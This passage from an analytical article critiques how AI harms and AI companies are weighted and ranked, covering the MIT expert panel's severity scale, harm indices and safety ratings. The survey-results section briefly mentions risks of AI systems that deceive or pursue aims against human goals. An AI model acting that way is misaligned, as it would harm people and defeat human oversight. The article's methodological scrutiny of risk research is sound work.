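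The EU has gone further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Its Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide whether to close a worker's account and bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state. It also bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive doesn't cover warehouse employees whose employers use similar software.

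### Letting a language model stand in for people

Surveys take time and money, so organisations look for substitutes. They can ask experts who is most vulnerable, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, or use a language model to predict what the affected people would think. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) tried the second approach on three AI systems: a medical tool that decides who needs surgery, a self-driving vehicle and a fraud detector that blocks payments.

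They first asked GPT-4o to list nine stakeholders for each system, including users, people directly affected and people indirectly affected. For the medical tool, these included surgeons, patients, relatives and administrators. They then described the system from each stakeholder's position and reworded each description in six ways, for example by changing the word order or the spelling. For every version, a risk assessment tool that runs on a language model picked risks from a standard list. A risk counted for a stakeholder only if it came up in every version that produced any risks. This strict rule removes results that depend on how a description happened to be worded.

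Yadav and colleagues recorded a conflict whenever at least two stakeholders differed on whether something was a risk.

| AI system | Simulated stakeholders | Risks considered | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (about 66%) |
| Self-driving vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (about 21%) |

Another program wrote rules to explain each judgment, in the form "this is a risk if X, despite Y". These rules can show where two stakeholders disagree about the same consideration. For instance, one might see no risk as long as a human reviews each decision, while another sees a risk despite the review. A company could use such disagreements to decide what to ask real surgeons and patients.

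The conflict rates are hard to interpret because a single dissenter is enough to create a conflict. Suppose nine simulated stakeholders have no real differences, and each flags a given risk at random 10% of the time. They would all agree on about 0.9⁹, or 39%, of risks and conflict on the other 61%, which is higher than the rate for the self-driving vehicle. The low rate for medical diagnosis could also mean that the strict rule removed most risks for everyone, which counts as agreement. The ninth stakeholder in the fraud case is missing because it produced no risks in any version, although a stakeholder who sees no danger is an important dissenter.

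Even if this method worked perfectly, it would not produce weights, because each answer is only "risk" or "not a risk". A patient's fear of a needless operation counts the same as an administrator's fear of a complaint. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit and a more basic one, that invented stakeholders may not respond as real people do. They did not compare the model's answers with those of real surgeons, patients or bank customers. Researchers could start testing this by asking a model to answer Pew's questions as the public and as AI experts, then checking whether it reproduces the 31-point gap on job loss.

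*Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2025) proposes simulating how different groups would rate harmful text, based on datasets of ratings by real people, and measuring how much the groups' risk estimates vary under each setting of an AI model. Developers would use the results as a sensitivity analysis to find the settings on which people are likely to disagree most, then take those cases to real communities.

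## The MIT expert panel that ranked 24 AI risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland took the more common approach of asking experts. In late 2025, they had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a single severity scale. Alexander Saeri and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers, rather than the experts, mostly decided how much one kind of harm counts against another when they defined each level of the scale beforehand for deaths, money, democracy and seven other areas of harm.

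### How the experts rated the risks

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so many more people rated some risks than others. For example, 163 experts claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency and 34 in environmental harm.

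For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Someone who expected severe harm from AI fraud but wasn't sure might put 60 points on "severe", 25 on "substantial" and 15 on "catastrophic".

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

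### The results

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
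| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

The order within the top five means little, since the mean severities differ by at most 0.05 and all the intervals overlap. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the panel, so they measure how much the average depends on which experts happened to answer, not how likely the experts are to be right.

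Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, and no estimate fell below 5%.

MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining these figures because the categories overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an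 interview for Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, so some experts may have counted the same disaster under both competition and its result.

The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though they defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, compared with the panel's one million.

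### How five levels become one number

To get a mean severity, the researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and average them. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart from the group that ran the study, sets out the calculation. For the expert in the fraud example, who put 25 points on "substantial", 60 on "severe" and 15 on "catastrophic", the mean is

0.25 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.9

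This gives every step the same weight, although the harm at each level is at least a hundred times larger in dollars than at the level below. Suppose one risk is certain to do minor harm, while another has a 90% chance of negligible harm and a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Their mean severities are 2.0 and 1.4, but if each loss is at the bottom of its dollar range, their expected losses are $10,000 and $10 billion.

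The real ranking also depends on this choice. Competitive dynamics ties for first on mean severity but has only the fourth-highest chance of catastrophe among the top five. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human goals, isn't in the top five on mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe is about 17%, well above the figure for false information, which is in the top five. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should therefore rank the risks by their chance of catastrophe instead of their mean severity.

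### What the severity anchors treat as equal

The table below shortens the anchors for four of the ten areas of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
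| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state |

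According to MIT FutureTech, experts had to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by the highest severity level that any of those harms reached. A $100 billion loss is therefore catastrophic even if nobody dies, and different harms at the same level count equally.

Dividing the money in each row by the deaths gives an implied amount of money per death. The last column compares this amount with the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $13.7 million. "Casualties" here seems to mean deaths, since the level below allows none.

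| Point on the scale | Deaths | Money | Implied value of one death | The department's value is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of "substantial" | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million | 14 times |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 | 1,370 times |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 137 times |

At the department's value, a million deaths are as bad as a $13.7 trillion loss, and a $100 billion loss is as bad as about 7,300 deaths. The panel's scale therefore gives money far more weight against lives than American safety regulators do. OpenAI's severity test gives lives more weight than the regulators do, implying about $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. That is a thousand times the figure implied by the panel's threshold for "catastrophic". An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's threshold, but the panel's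 scale rates those deaths as only "severe", the same level as a $100 million loss.

Saeri and colleagues didn't intend these pairs to put a price on a life, and the ranges are wide. The low value of a death also matters less for disasters that cause both deaths and financial losses. A pandemic that killed 900,000 people would almost certainly cost more than $100 billion, so its financial cost alone would make it catastrophic. The anchors matter most for mainly financial harms, such as fraud and lost wages, because these can reach the top level without any deaths.

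Some experts reasoned this way in their written comments. One pointed out that putting a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each out of work for a year would be "catastrophic harm", even in a future where society was flourishing. In comments on both fraud and cyberattacks, experts put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year ($100 billion over five years) and argued that losses had already passed it.

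A 10% chance of catastrophe on this scale is therefore very different from a 10% chance of a million deaths. Neil Thompson, who supervised the research, told MIT Sloan that in nuclear power or aviation, risks at that level "would be treated as intolerable". That is true of accidents that kill people, but part of the panel's 10% may come from outcomes like the engineers' lost salaries, and aviation regulators don't set limits on job losses.

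The anchors for democracy and privacy are harder to compare with other harms. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Their scale treats such suppression as equal to 1 to 99 casualties, or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. It rates election interference as only "minor", equal to a serious injury or a $10,000 loss. It ranks a leak of 1.1 million people's data as equal to an authoritarian takeover.

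The researchers concede that the levels may not match across areas. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

### A scale built for single incidents

The anchors are based on CSET's AI Harm Framework, which left the severity of harms to future versions, and a severity scale by Simon Mylius, who probably supplied most of the levels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes using a language model to rate reported AI incidents on a similar scale.

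The panel used its version to rate all the harm that a kind of risk might do worldwide in five years. A $10,000 limit for "negligible" is sensible for a single incident, but five years of worldwide harm would almost always exceed it. One expert noted that lawyers had used court briefs containing false AI output, which could easily cost $10,000 in one case. Another gave the example of 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 a year and lose a year's work. Their combined loss of $10 million would count as "substantial", the same level as dozens of deaths. Experts who reasoned like this had little reason to use the bottom two levels. That pushes all the averages up and closer together, and may help explain why the top five are nearly tied.

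Shortly before the survey, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for the top level, "catastrophic", from $10 billion to $100 billion in damage. Six people had tested the questionnaire while describing their thoughts aloud, and they found $10 billion too low compared with the other anchors. Estimates of the damage from cybercrime also already exceeded that amount. The death toll for the level stayed at one million, so the implied value of a death at that threshold rose from $10,000 to $100,000.

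The researchers kept the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. One expert asked which level to choose for such a loss. The researchers thought a sixth level would make the survey harder to answer without making it much more precise.

They also acknowledge that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line. With the old threshold, more than 18 risks would probably have been above 10%. If they had set the threshold at $13.7 trillion, to match the Department of Transportation's value for a million deaths, there would probably have been fewer.

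### Overreliance: 8th or 20th?

The survey also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, without using the severity scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%. Both ranked in the top five by severity. But overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting AI in a medical emergency, ranked 8th as a concern and 20th by severity.

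One likely reason is that none of the ten areas of harm fits it well. If someone follows a chatbot's advice and dies, the death counts as physical harm, but no area covers millions of people gradually losing their judgment or their friendships. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a related project that rates reported incidents, uses the same ten areas and adds psychological and epistemic harm.

Experts may also have cared about things that severity leaves out. One who chose overreliance deliberately passed over risks that companies and governments would probably fix soon, such as privacy breaches. This expert looked for risks that would be hard to undo, and wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". The European Commission also gives weight to irreversibility when it considers adding a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list.

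The gap could also arise because different groups answered the two questions. Only the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance could rate its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues mention that a risk may seem more striking to people outside the field. If their published data link each person's answers, other researchers could check whether those 111 were as worried about overreliance as everyone else.

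### The case for a common scale

Saeri and colleagues defend their scale on practical grounds. Organisations can't deal with every risk at once, and under the international standard on risk management they should put the largest expected harms first. Comparing 24 risks this way requires a scale that applies to all of them. A scale based only on deaths would have been clearer, but it would have left out discrimination and most harm to democracy. The researchers used the best set of anchors they could find, tested it and accepted some imprecision. In their view, fixing the anchors would take a separate Delphi study.

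This is a good argument for a common scale, and publishing the anchors in full is more than many organisations do. Nobody could have worked out the implied value of a death if the survey had used only a rating from 1 to 5.

It is a weaker defence of how the researchers collected the answers. Experts gave one set of probabilities for each risk in each scenario, so nobody can tell whether they had deaths, money or elections in mind. Readers who think a death should count for more than $100,000 therefore can't recalculate the ranking. Rating every area of harm separately would have solved this, but an expert who covered all 24 risks would have had to fill in 480 sets of probabilities instead of 48. Asking which area of harm had determined the highest level would have been less work.

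A Delphi study on the anchors would help only if the right people took part. Experts know more than the public about how likely a cyberattack is, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how many data leaks are as bad as a death.

### Who was on the panel, and who was not

More than two-thirds of the experts who gave their type of employer worked for universities or other research organisations.

| Employer | Experts | Share |
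|---|---|---|
| University | 102 | 44.9% |
| Other research organisation | 54 | 23.8% |
| Other company | 30 | 13.2% |
| Other organisation | 20 | 8.8% |
| Government | 12 | 5.3% |
| Frontier AI company | 9 | 4.0% |

About 79% of the experts who gave a region were from North America or Europe, while three were from Latin America and the Caribbean and two were from Africa. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Someone who had worked for ten years in a warehouse where software set the pace would not have qualified on that basis.

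The questions about who is vulnerable also had no separate category for workers. The survey divided everyone involved with AI into seven groups: two kinds of developer, organisations that deploy AI, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users, and "affected stakeholders". The last group includes employees subject to AI decisions as well as consumers and the general public, so its average can't show whether a delivery rider is more exposed than someone who sees an AI-written advert.

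Some experts tried to work around this. One wanted another category for people refused a loan or a job because of a biased system, apparently without realising that "affected stakeholder" was meant to include them. Another, commenting on inequality and unemployment, wrote a separate list with back-office staff and gig workers at the top. The panel as a whole took job loss seriously, since inequality and unemployment was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. In Pew's survey, by contrast, far fewer AI experts than members of the public were very worried about jobs.

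The 14 industry sectors had similar problems. Experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable, and accommodation and food services as one of the least. But the survey put charities and religious organisations in the same category as hotels and restaurants. One expert objected that an attack on a charity can be especially harmful, citing a 2022 breach at the International Committee of the Red Cross. The breach exposed the data of more than 515,000 people, including some separated from their families by war.

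The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. At least two of the paper's 188 authors work for the bank. Most of the authors were panellists, and those with competing interests had no part in the design or analysis. A bank is an unusual reviewer for a scale that compares financial losses with deaths, but there's no sign that it shaped the scale's anchors.

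The scale also leaves out harm to nonhumans, except for environmental damage. One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but none of the ten areas of harm covered them. Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might be far worse than that in all factory farming. An average severity rating can hardly represent that view. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and warn readers not to take its low rating to mean it is unimportant. They also say they probably undercounted harm to animals. The scale counts the extinction of a species as "severe" environmental damage but leaves out the suffering of individual animals.

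### The most vulnerable are not the most responsible

Experts also rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable each of the seven groups was to each risk and how responsible it was for addressing that risk. Users and affected stakeholders had a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders mostly had a median responsibility of 2 or 3, compared with 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose models and for governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. Developers were also moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Providers of data and computing power were the least vulnerable group.

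This result is more reliable than the severity ranking because it doesn't depend on how many dollars equal a death. Experts also agreed more. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median. 81% of ratings met that test when the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable".

The survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (who should act), capability (who can act) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm), and left each expert to decide how much each part counted. One expert rated governments as only minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Another argued that chatbot makers shouldn't have to protect call-centre workers, just as makers of solar panels don't have to look after coal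 miners, because the duty belongs to the employer who replaces the workers. Saeri and colleagues say that better evidence could settle most disagreements about vulnerability, but that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values.

In dangerous industries, the people most at risk are normally not the ones responsible for preventing harm. Airline passengers are most at risk in a crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. Enforceable standards and liability for accidents give manufacturers and airlines reasons to protect them. Saeri and colleagues think that such rules for AI are either new or missing. A developer that slows down to make its models safer bears the full burden, while most of the benefit goes to other people. In MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they conclude that voluntary action isn't enough and that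 AI needs rules and ways to enforce them. The study can't show which rules would work, since the researchers didn't ask the experts how effective or expensive any measure would be.

One panellist warned that making affected people responsible for risks they can't control "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". That is a good reason not to ask job applicants to fix a hiring tool, but it doesn't justify excluding them from decisions about how much a wrongful rejection counts. In this study, the groups that experts considered most vulnerable had no formal part in setting the anchors.

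The anchors could soon affect how outsiders judge companies. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers plan to examine public documents from AI developers and other large companies to check whether the companies' responses are in proportion to the experts' concern. If they measure concern by mean severity, a company that ignores its users' emotional dependence will look less negligent than if they use the experts' own lists of top concerns.

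## Indices that score AI incidents and AI companies

The MIT panel estimated harm that AI might do by 2030. Other researchers use databases of reported incidents to score the harm that AI systems have already done, and several organisations grade the companies that build them. Some of these researchers and organisations try to avoid numerical weights by asking only for a ranking by severity or by leaving the weighting to reviewers.

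### Scoring harms by who was hurt

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rank harms without deciding how much worse one is than another. Someone first ranks the groups that AI affects by how severe harm to them is considered. For each category of harm, such as financial or physical, the method then calculates how high in this ranking the victims tend to be.

They adapt the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a country's income is spread. The horizontal axis shows the cumulative share of a category's incidents, starting with the lowest-ranked group of victims. The vertical axis shows each group's rank divided by the number of groups, M. The score, called AIH, is the area under the curve. Since the curve is made of straight lines, the area comes to

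AIH = f1 × 1/(2M) + f2 × 3/(2M) + ... + fM × (2M − 1)/(2M)

where f1 is the share of incidents that hurt the lowest-ranked group, f2 the share that hurt the next group, and so on.

Here is an invented example with three groups, ranked business, workers, general public. The multipliers are 1/6, 3/6 and 5/6.

| Harm | Business | Workers | General public | AIH | AIH if workers and public swap places |
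|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Political | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Political harm comes first in the original order and physical harm comes first after the swap, although the incidents are the same.

The formula is a weighted sum that replaces whatever numbers people choose with equally spaced weights. As Vei and colleagues stress, only the order of the groups matters, so giving the top group a 10 instead of a 9 would change nothing. With the nine groups in the study, the weights run from 1/18 to 17/18. An incident that harms the general public, the top group, counts 17 times as much as one that harms an artist, the bottom group, and nearly twice as much as one that harms a worker. People who accept the order but think the gaps should be smaller would have to supply numbers, which the method was meant to avoid.

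Vei and colleagues applied the method to 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024, using incidents from AIAAIC, a public database. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73 each. Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. The researchers conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

The scores don't support this conclusion well, because they depend on who was hurt and not on how badly. A death and a bruise count the same if both victims are users. Physical harm scores high because its victims were often vulnerable people, a group near the top of the order, and it would have scored the same if every injury had been trivial. AIH is also an average, so it can fall when more people are harmed. For example, the score for political harm would fall if reporters found another hundred political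 incidents and all the victims were artists.

The researchers chose the order of the groups themselves and call it illustrative. It ranks workers fifth, below users, and vulnerable groups below the government and the general public. Reversing the order would replace each score with 1 minus that score, so political harm would drop to last at 0.15 and financial harm would come first at 0.49. Few people would choose exactly the reversed order, but many might move vulnerable groups to the top.

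Vei and colleagues tested other orders by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, and the ranking of harms hardly changed. But each swap changes a category's score by only a ninth of the difference between the two groups' shares of incidents. The test therefore shows that small disagreements about the order don't matter much, but it is little help in predicting the effect of a larger change, such as a trade union moving workers from fifth place to first. The study also calculates the highest and lowest score each category could get under any order, which for political harm are 0.86 and 0.13.

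As another check, Vei and colleagues compared AIH with the Criticality Index, an older measure from cybersecurity. They also prove that each measure is a linear function of the other, so the close agreement they found was guaranteed.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications and severity ratings to reports from a public collection, the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 version of the tracker with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, which are much like the areas on the MIT panel's severity scale. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater inferred from the report. If a deepfake scam emptied a pensioner's savings account, for example, the lost savings would be direct harm,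 and the cost to relatives who then had to support the pensioner would be indirect harm.

Giudici and colleagues first calculated AIH separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. This time they ranked the severity ratings instead of groups of victims, so a high score does mean that more incidents had high ratings.

They then combined the three sets of ratings with an extension of the Gini index, which normally measures inequality of income. For each kind of harm, they counted how many incidents had each rating from 1 to 5 and measured how unequal the five counts were. One version of the index is

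R = 1/(2dn²) × Σi Σj √( Σs (ais − ajs)² / ms² )

In the formula, n is the number of rating levels (5) and d is the number of pathways (3), which are direct, indirect and inferred. ais is the number of incidents at level i in pathway s, and ms is the average count per level in that pathway. The formula adds up the differences between every pair of levels.

| Kind of harm | AIH, direct harm only | Gini index R, all three pathways |
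|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.450 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.420 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.387 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms have the highest Gini indices. Giudici and colleagues suggest that these five may deserve closer examination when people decide what to fix first.

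### High concentration, low severity

The two columns of scores rank the kinds of harm in almost exactly opposite orders, and the reversal is exact with another version of the Gini index that the study reports. The kinds of harm that seem to need the most attention are therefore the ones with the lowest direct severity.

This happens because the Gini index measures whether incidents are concentrated at one rating, regardless of which one. Suppose all 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 for some kind of harm, in all three pathways. The count at level 1 is five times the average and the other counts are zero, so R is 8 × 5√3 / 150, or about 0.462. R would be the same if every incident had a rating of 5. If the incidents were spread evenly over the five levels, with about 300 at the worst level, R would be zero.

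Environmental harm has an R of 0.461, almost the maximum for incidents that all share one rating. Its AIH of 0.250 means that almost every incident was rated 1, since a rating of 1 adds 0.25 to the average and a rating of 5 adds about 0.92. Environmental harm ranked first because the tracker recorded hardly any of it.

Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself indicate greater severity, more incidents, more victims or greater importance to society. They are right, but this removes the reason for using the index to set priorities. An agency that wants to know which harms were worst would do better with the simpler AIH scores, where malicious content ranks first for direct harm.

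### Reporting as a weight

Even those simpler scores depend on which incidents reach the database. The tracker puts each incident in one of seven domains.

| Domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 |
| Misinformation | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 112 |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 |

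There are about 24 recorded incidents of malicious use for every incident of socioeconomic or environmental harm. Part of this difference may be real, but part may arise because some harms are easier to report. A deepfake scam happens on a particular day to a particular victim, and makes a good news story. When a company gradually replaces its translators with software, or a data centre uses up a town's water over several years, there may never be a single event to report.

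The AIH score for each kind of harm is an average over all 1,498 incidents, so a domain with few reports can hardly affect it. If all 24 socioeconomic and environmental incidents had the maximum rating for direct environmental damage, and every other incident had a 1, the environmental score would rise from 0.250 to 0.261 and would still rank only eighth out of ten, below physical harm. Journalists who choose which stories to cover, and volunteers who submit them, therefore influence the ranking more than anyone who rates the incidents.

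Classification also affects which harms a reader finds. The tracker lists warehouse workers as the people harmed in a 2018 incident, but classifies it as an AI system failure rather than a socioeconomic harm. Someone who looked for harm to workers only in the socioeconomic domain, the smallest, would miss it.

### Less than one per cent for public consultation

Ratings of AI companies mostly score what the companies do to prevent harm. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates developers' frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. SaferAI scores each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria and weights them by its own judgment of their importance. The criteria fall under four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

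Within each dimension the weights are nested, so a reader has to multiply several percentages to find out what a criterion is worth. A July 2025 scoring file on the Future of Life Institute's website gives the weights for risk analysis and evaluation. One criterion asks whether the company consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, when it decides how much risk is acceptable. It makes up 50% of "process to define the tolerance", which is 20% of "setting a risk tolerance", which is 35% of a dimension worth 25%:

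0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.00875

Consultation counts for 0.875% of the total. All five companies in the file (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) scored zero on it.

By the same calculation, describing in words the warning signs that would trigger stronger safeguards is worth 2.2%, and a policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25%. A company that held a thorough public consultation would gain less than one point out of a hundred. It could also get full marks for consultation without consulting the public, because guidance from regulators counts too.

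As long as every company scores zero on this criterion, its weight doesn't affect their ranking. Raising it to 50% and shrinking the others in proportion would halve every company's total and leave the order unchanged. The weight matters only as an incentive for the first company to consult someone, and at 0.875% that incentive is small. SaferAI based its criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and uses them to check whether companies manage risk systematically, so a low weight is understandable. But a risk tolerance is a decision about how much harm other people should bear, so affected people would have the most to contribute on this criterion.

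### Dropping governance from SaferAI's ranking

Stelling and colleagues published twelve companies' scores on each dimension, so anyone can recalculate the ranking. The table weights three dimensions equally and leaves out the fourth, governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions.

| Company | Published score | Score without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
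| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, which happens once the weight on governance falls from 25% to below about 19%. G42, a United Arab Emirates company, falls from third place to fifth. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. All the companies score low whatever the weights, and this finding is more reliable than the order of the top two.

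Raters' choice of what to assess matters more than the weights. SaferAI assesses only the companies' frameworks, and ranks Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and contains firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch (2025), a rating by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also counts what companies do, including their safety research, weighted at 14%. It gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%.

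### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known rating of AI companies twice a year. According to its *AI Safety Index* (2025), SaferAI analyzed one of the index's six domains, safety frameworks. The nested weights are SaferAI's and don't determine the grades in the index, because an expert panel read SaferAI's analysis and then graded the companies as it saw fit. If the panel had followed SaferAI's weights exactly, public consultation would have been worth a sixth of 0.875%, or about 0.15% of the overall grade.

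The newest edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July and covers nine companies. It still uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that domain, but leaves all scoring to its panel of seven experts. They gave each company a letter grade, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

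| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
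| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The index has 37 indicators but no fixed weights for them, so each expert reviewer decides how much a benchmark result counts relative to a wrongful-death lawsuit. Readers can't see these weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledges a tension between giving reviewers this discretion and grading companies consistently.

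The institute takes a simple average of the domains, so harm that AI is doing now counts for one sixth of the grade. Information sharing also counts for one sixth, although it includes whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe.

The current-harms domain has nine indicators, including four groups of safety benchmarks, watermarking and user privacy. None covers job loss or the treatment of workers. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that it probably understates the damage. In 2026 the institute added two indicators, one on military use and one on major safety incidents, which previously had no indicator of their own in this domain. The addition may help explain why xAI fell from a D+ for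 current harms in summer 2025 to an F. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of minors.

The letter grades can be used to roughly recalculate the ranking with different weights, though they lose some of the detail in the reviewers' averages. Anthropic has the highest or joint highest grade in every domain, so it stays at or near the top under any weights. Meta's fourth place depends more on the weights, because it has a D- for current harms, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both have a C-. If the weight on current harms rose from 17% to about 39% and the other domains shared the rest equally, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta. At about 44%, Z.ai would too. A regulator concerned with the harm chatbots are doing to users today could reasonably choose such weights, while someone worried mainly about future catastrophes would keep Meta fourth.

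### How companies have responded

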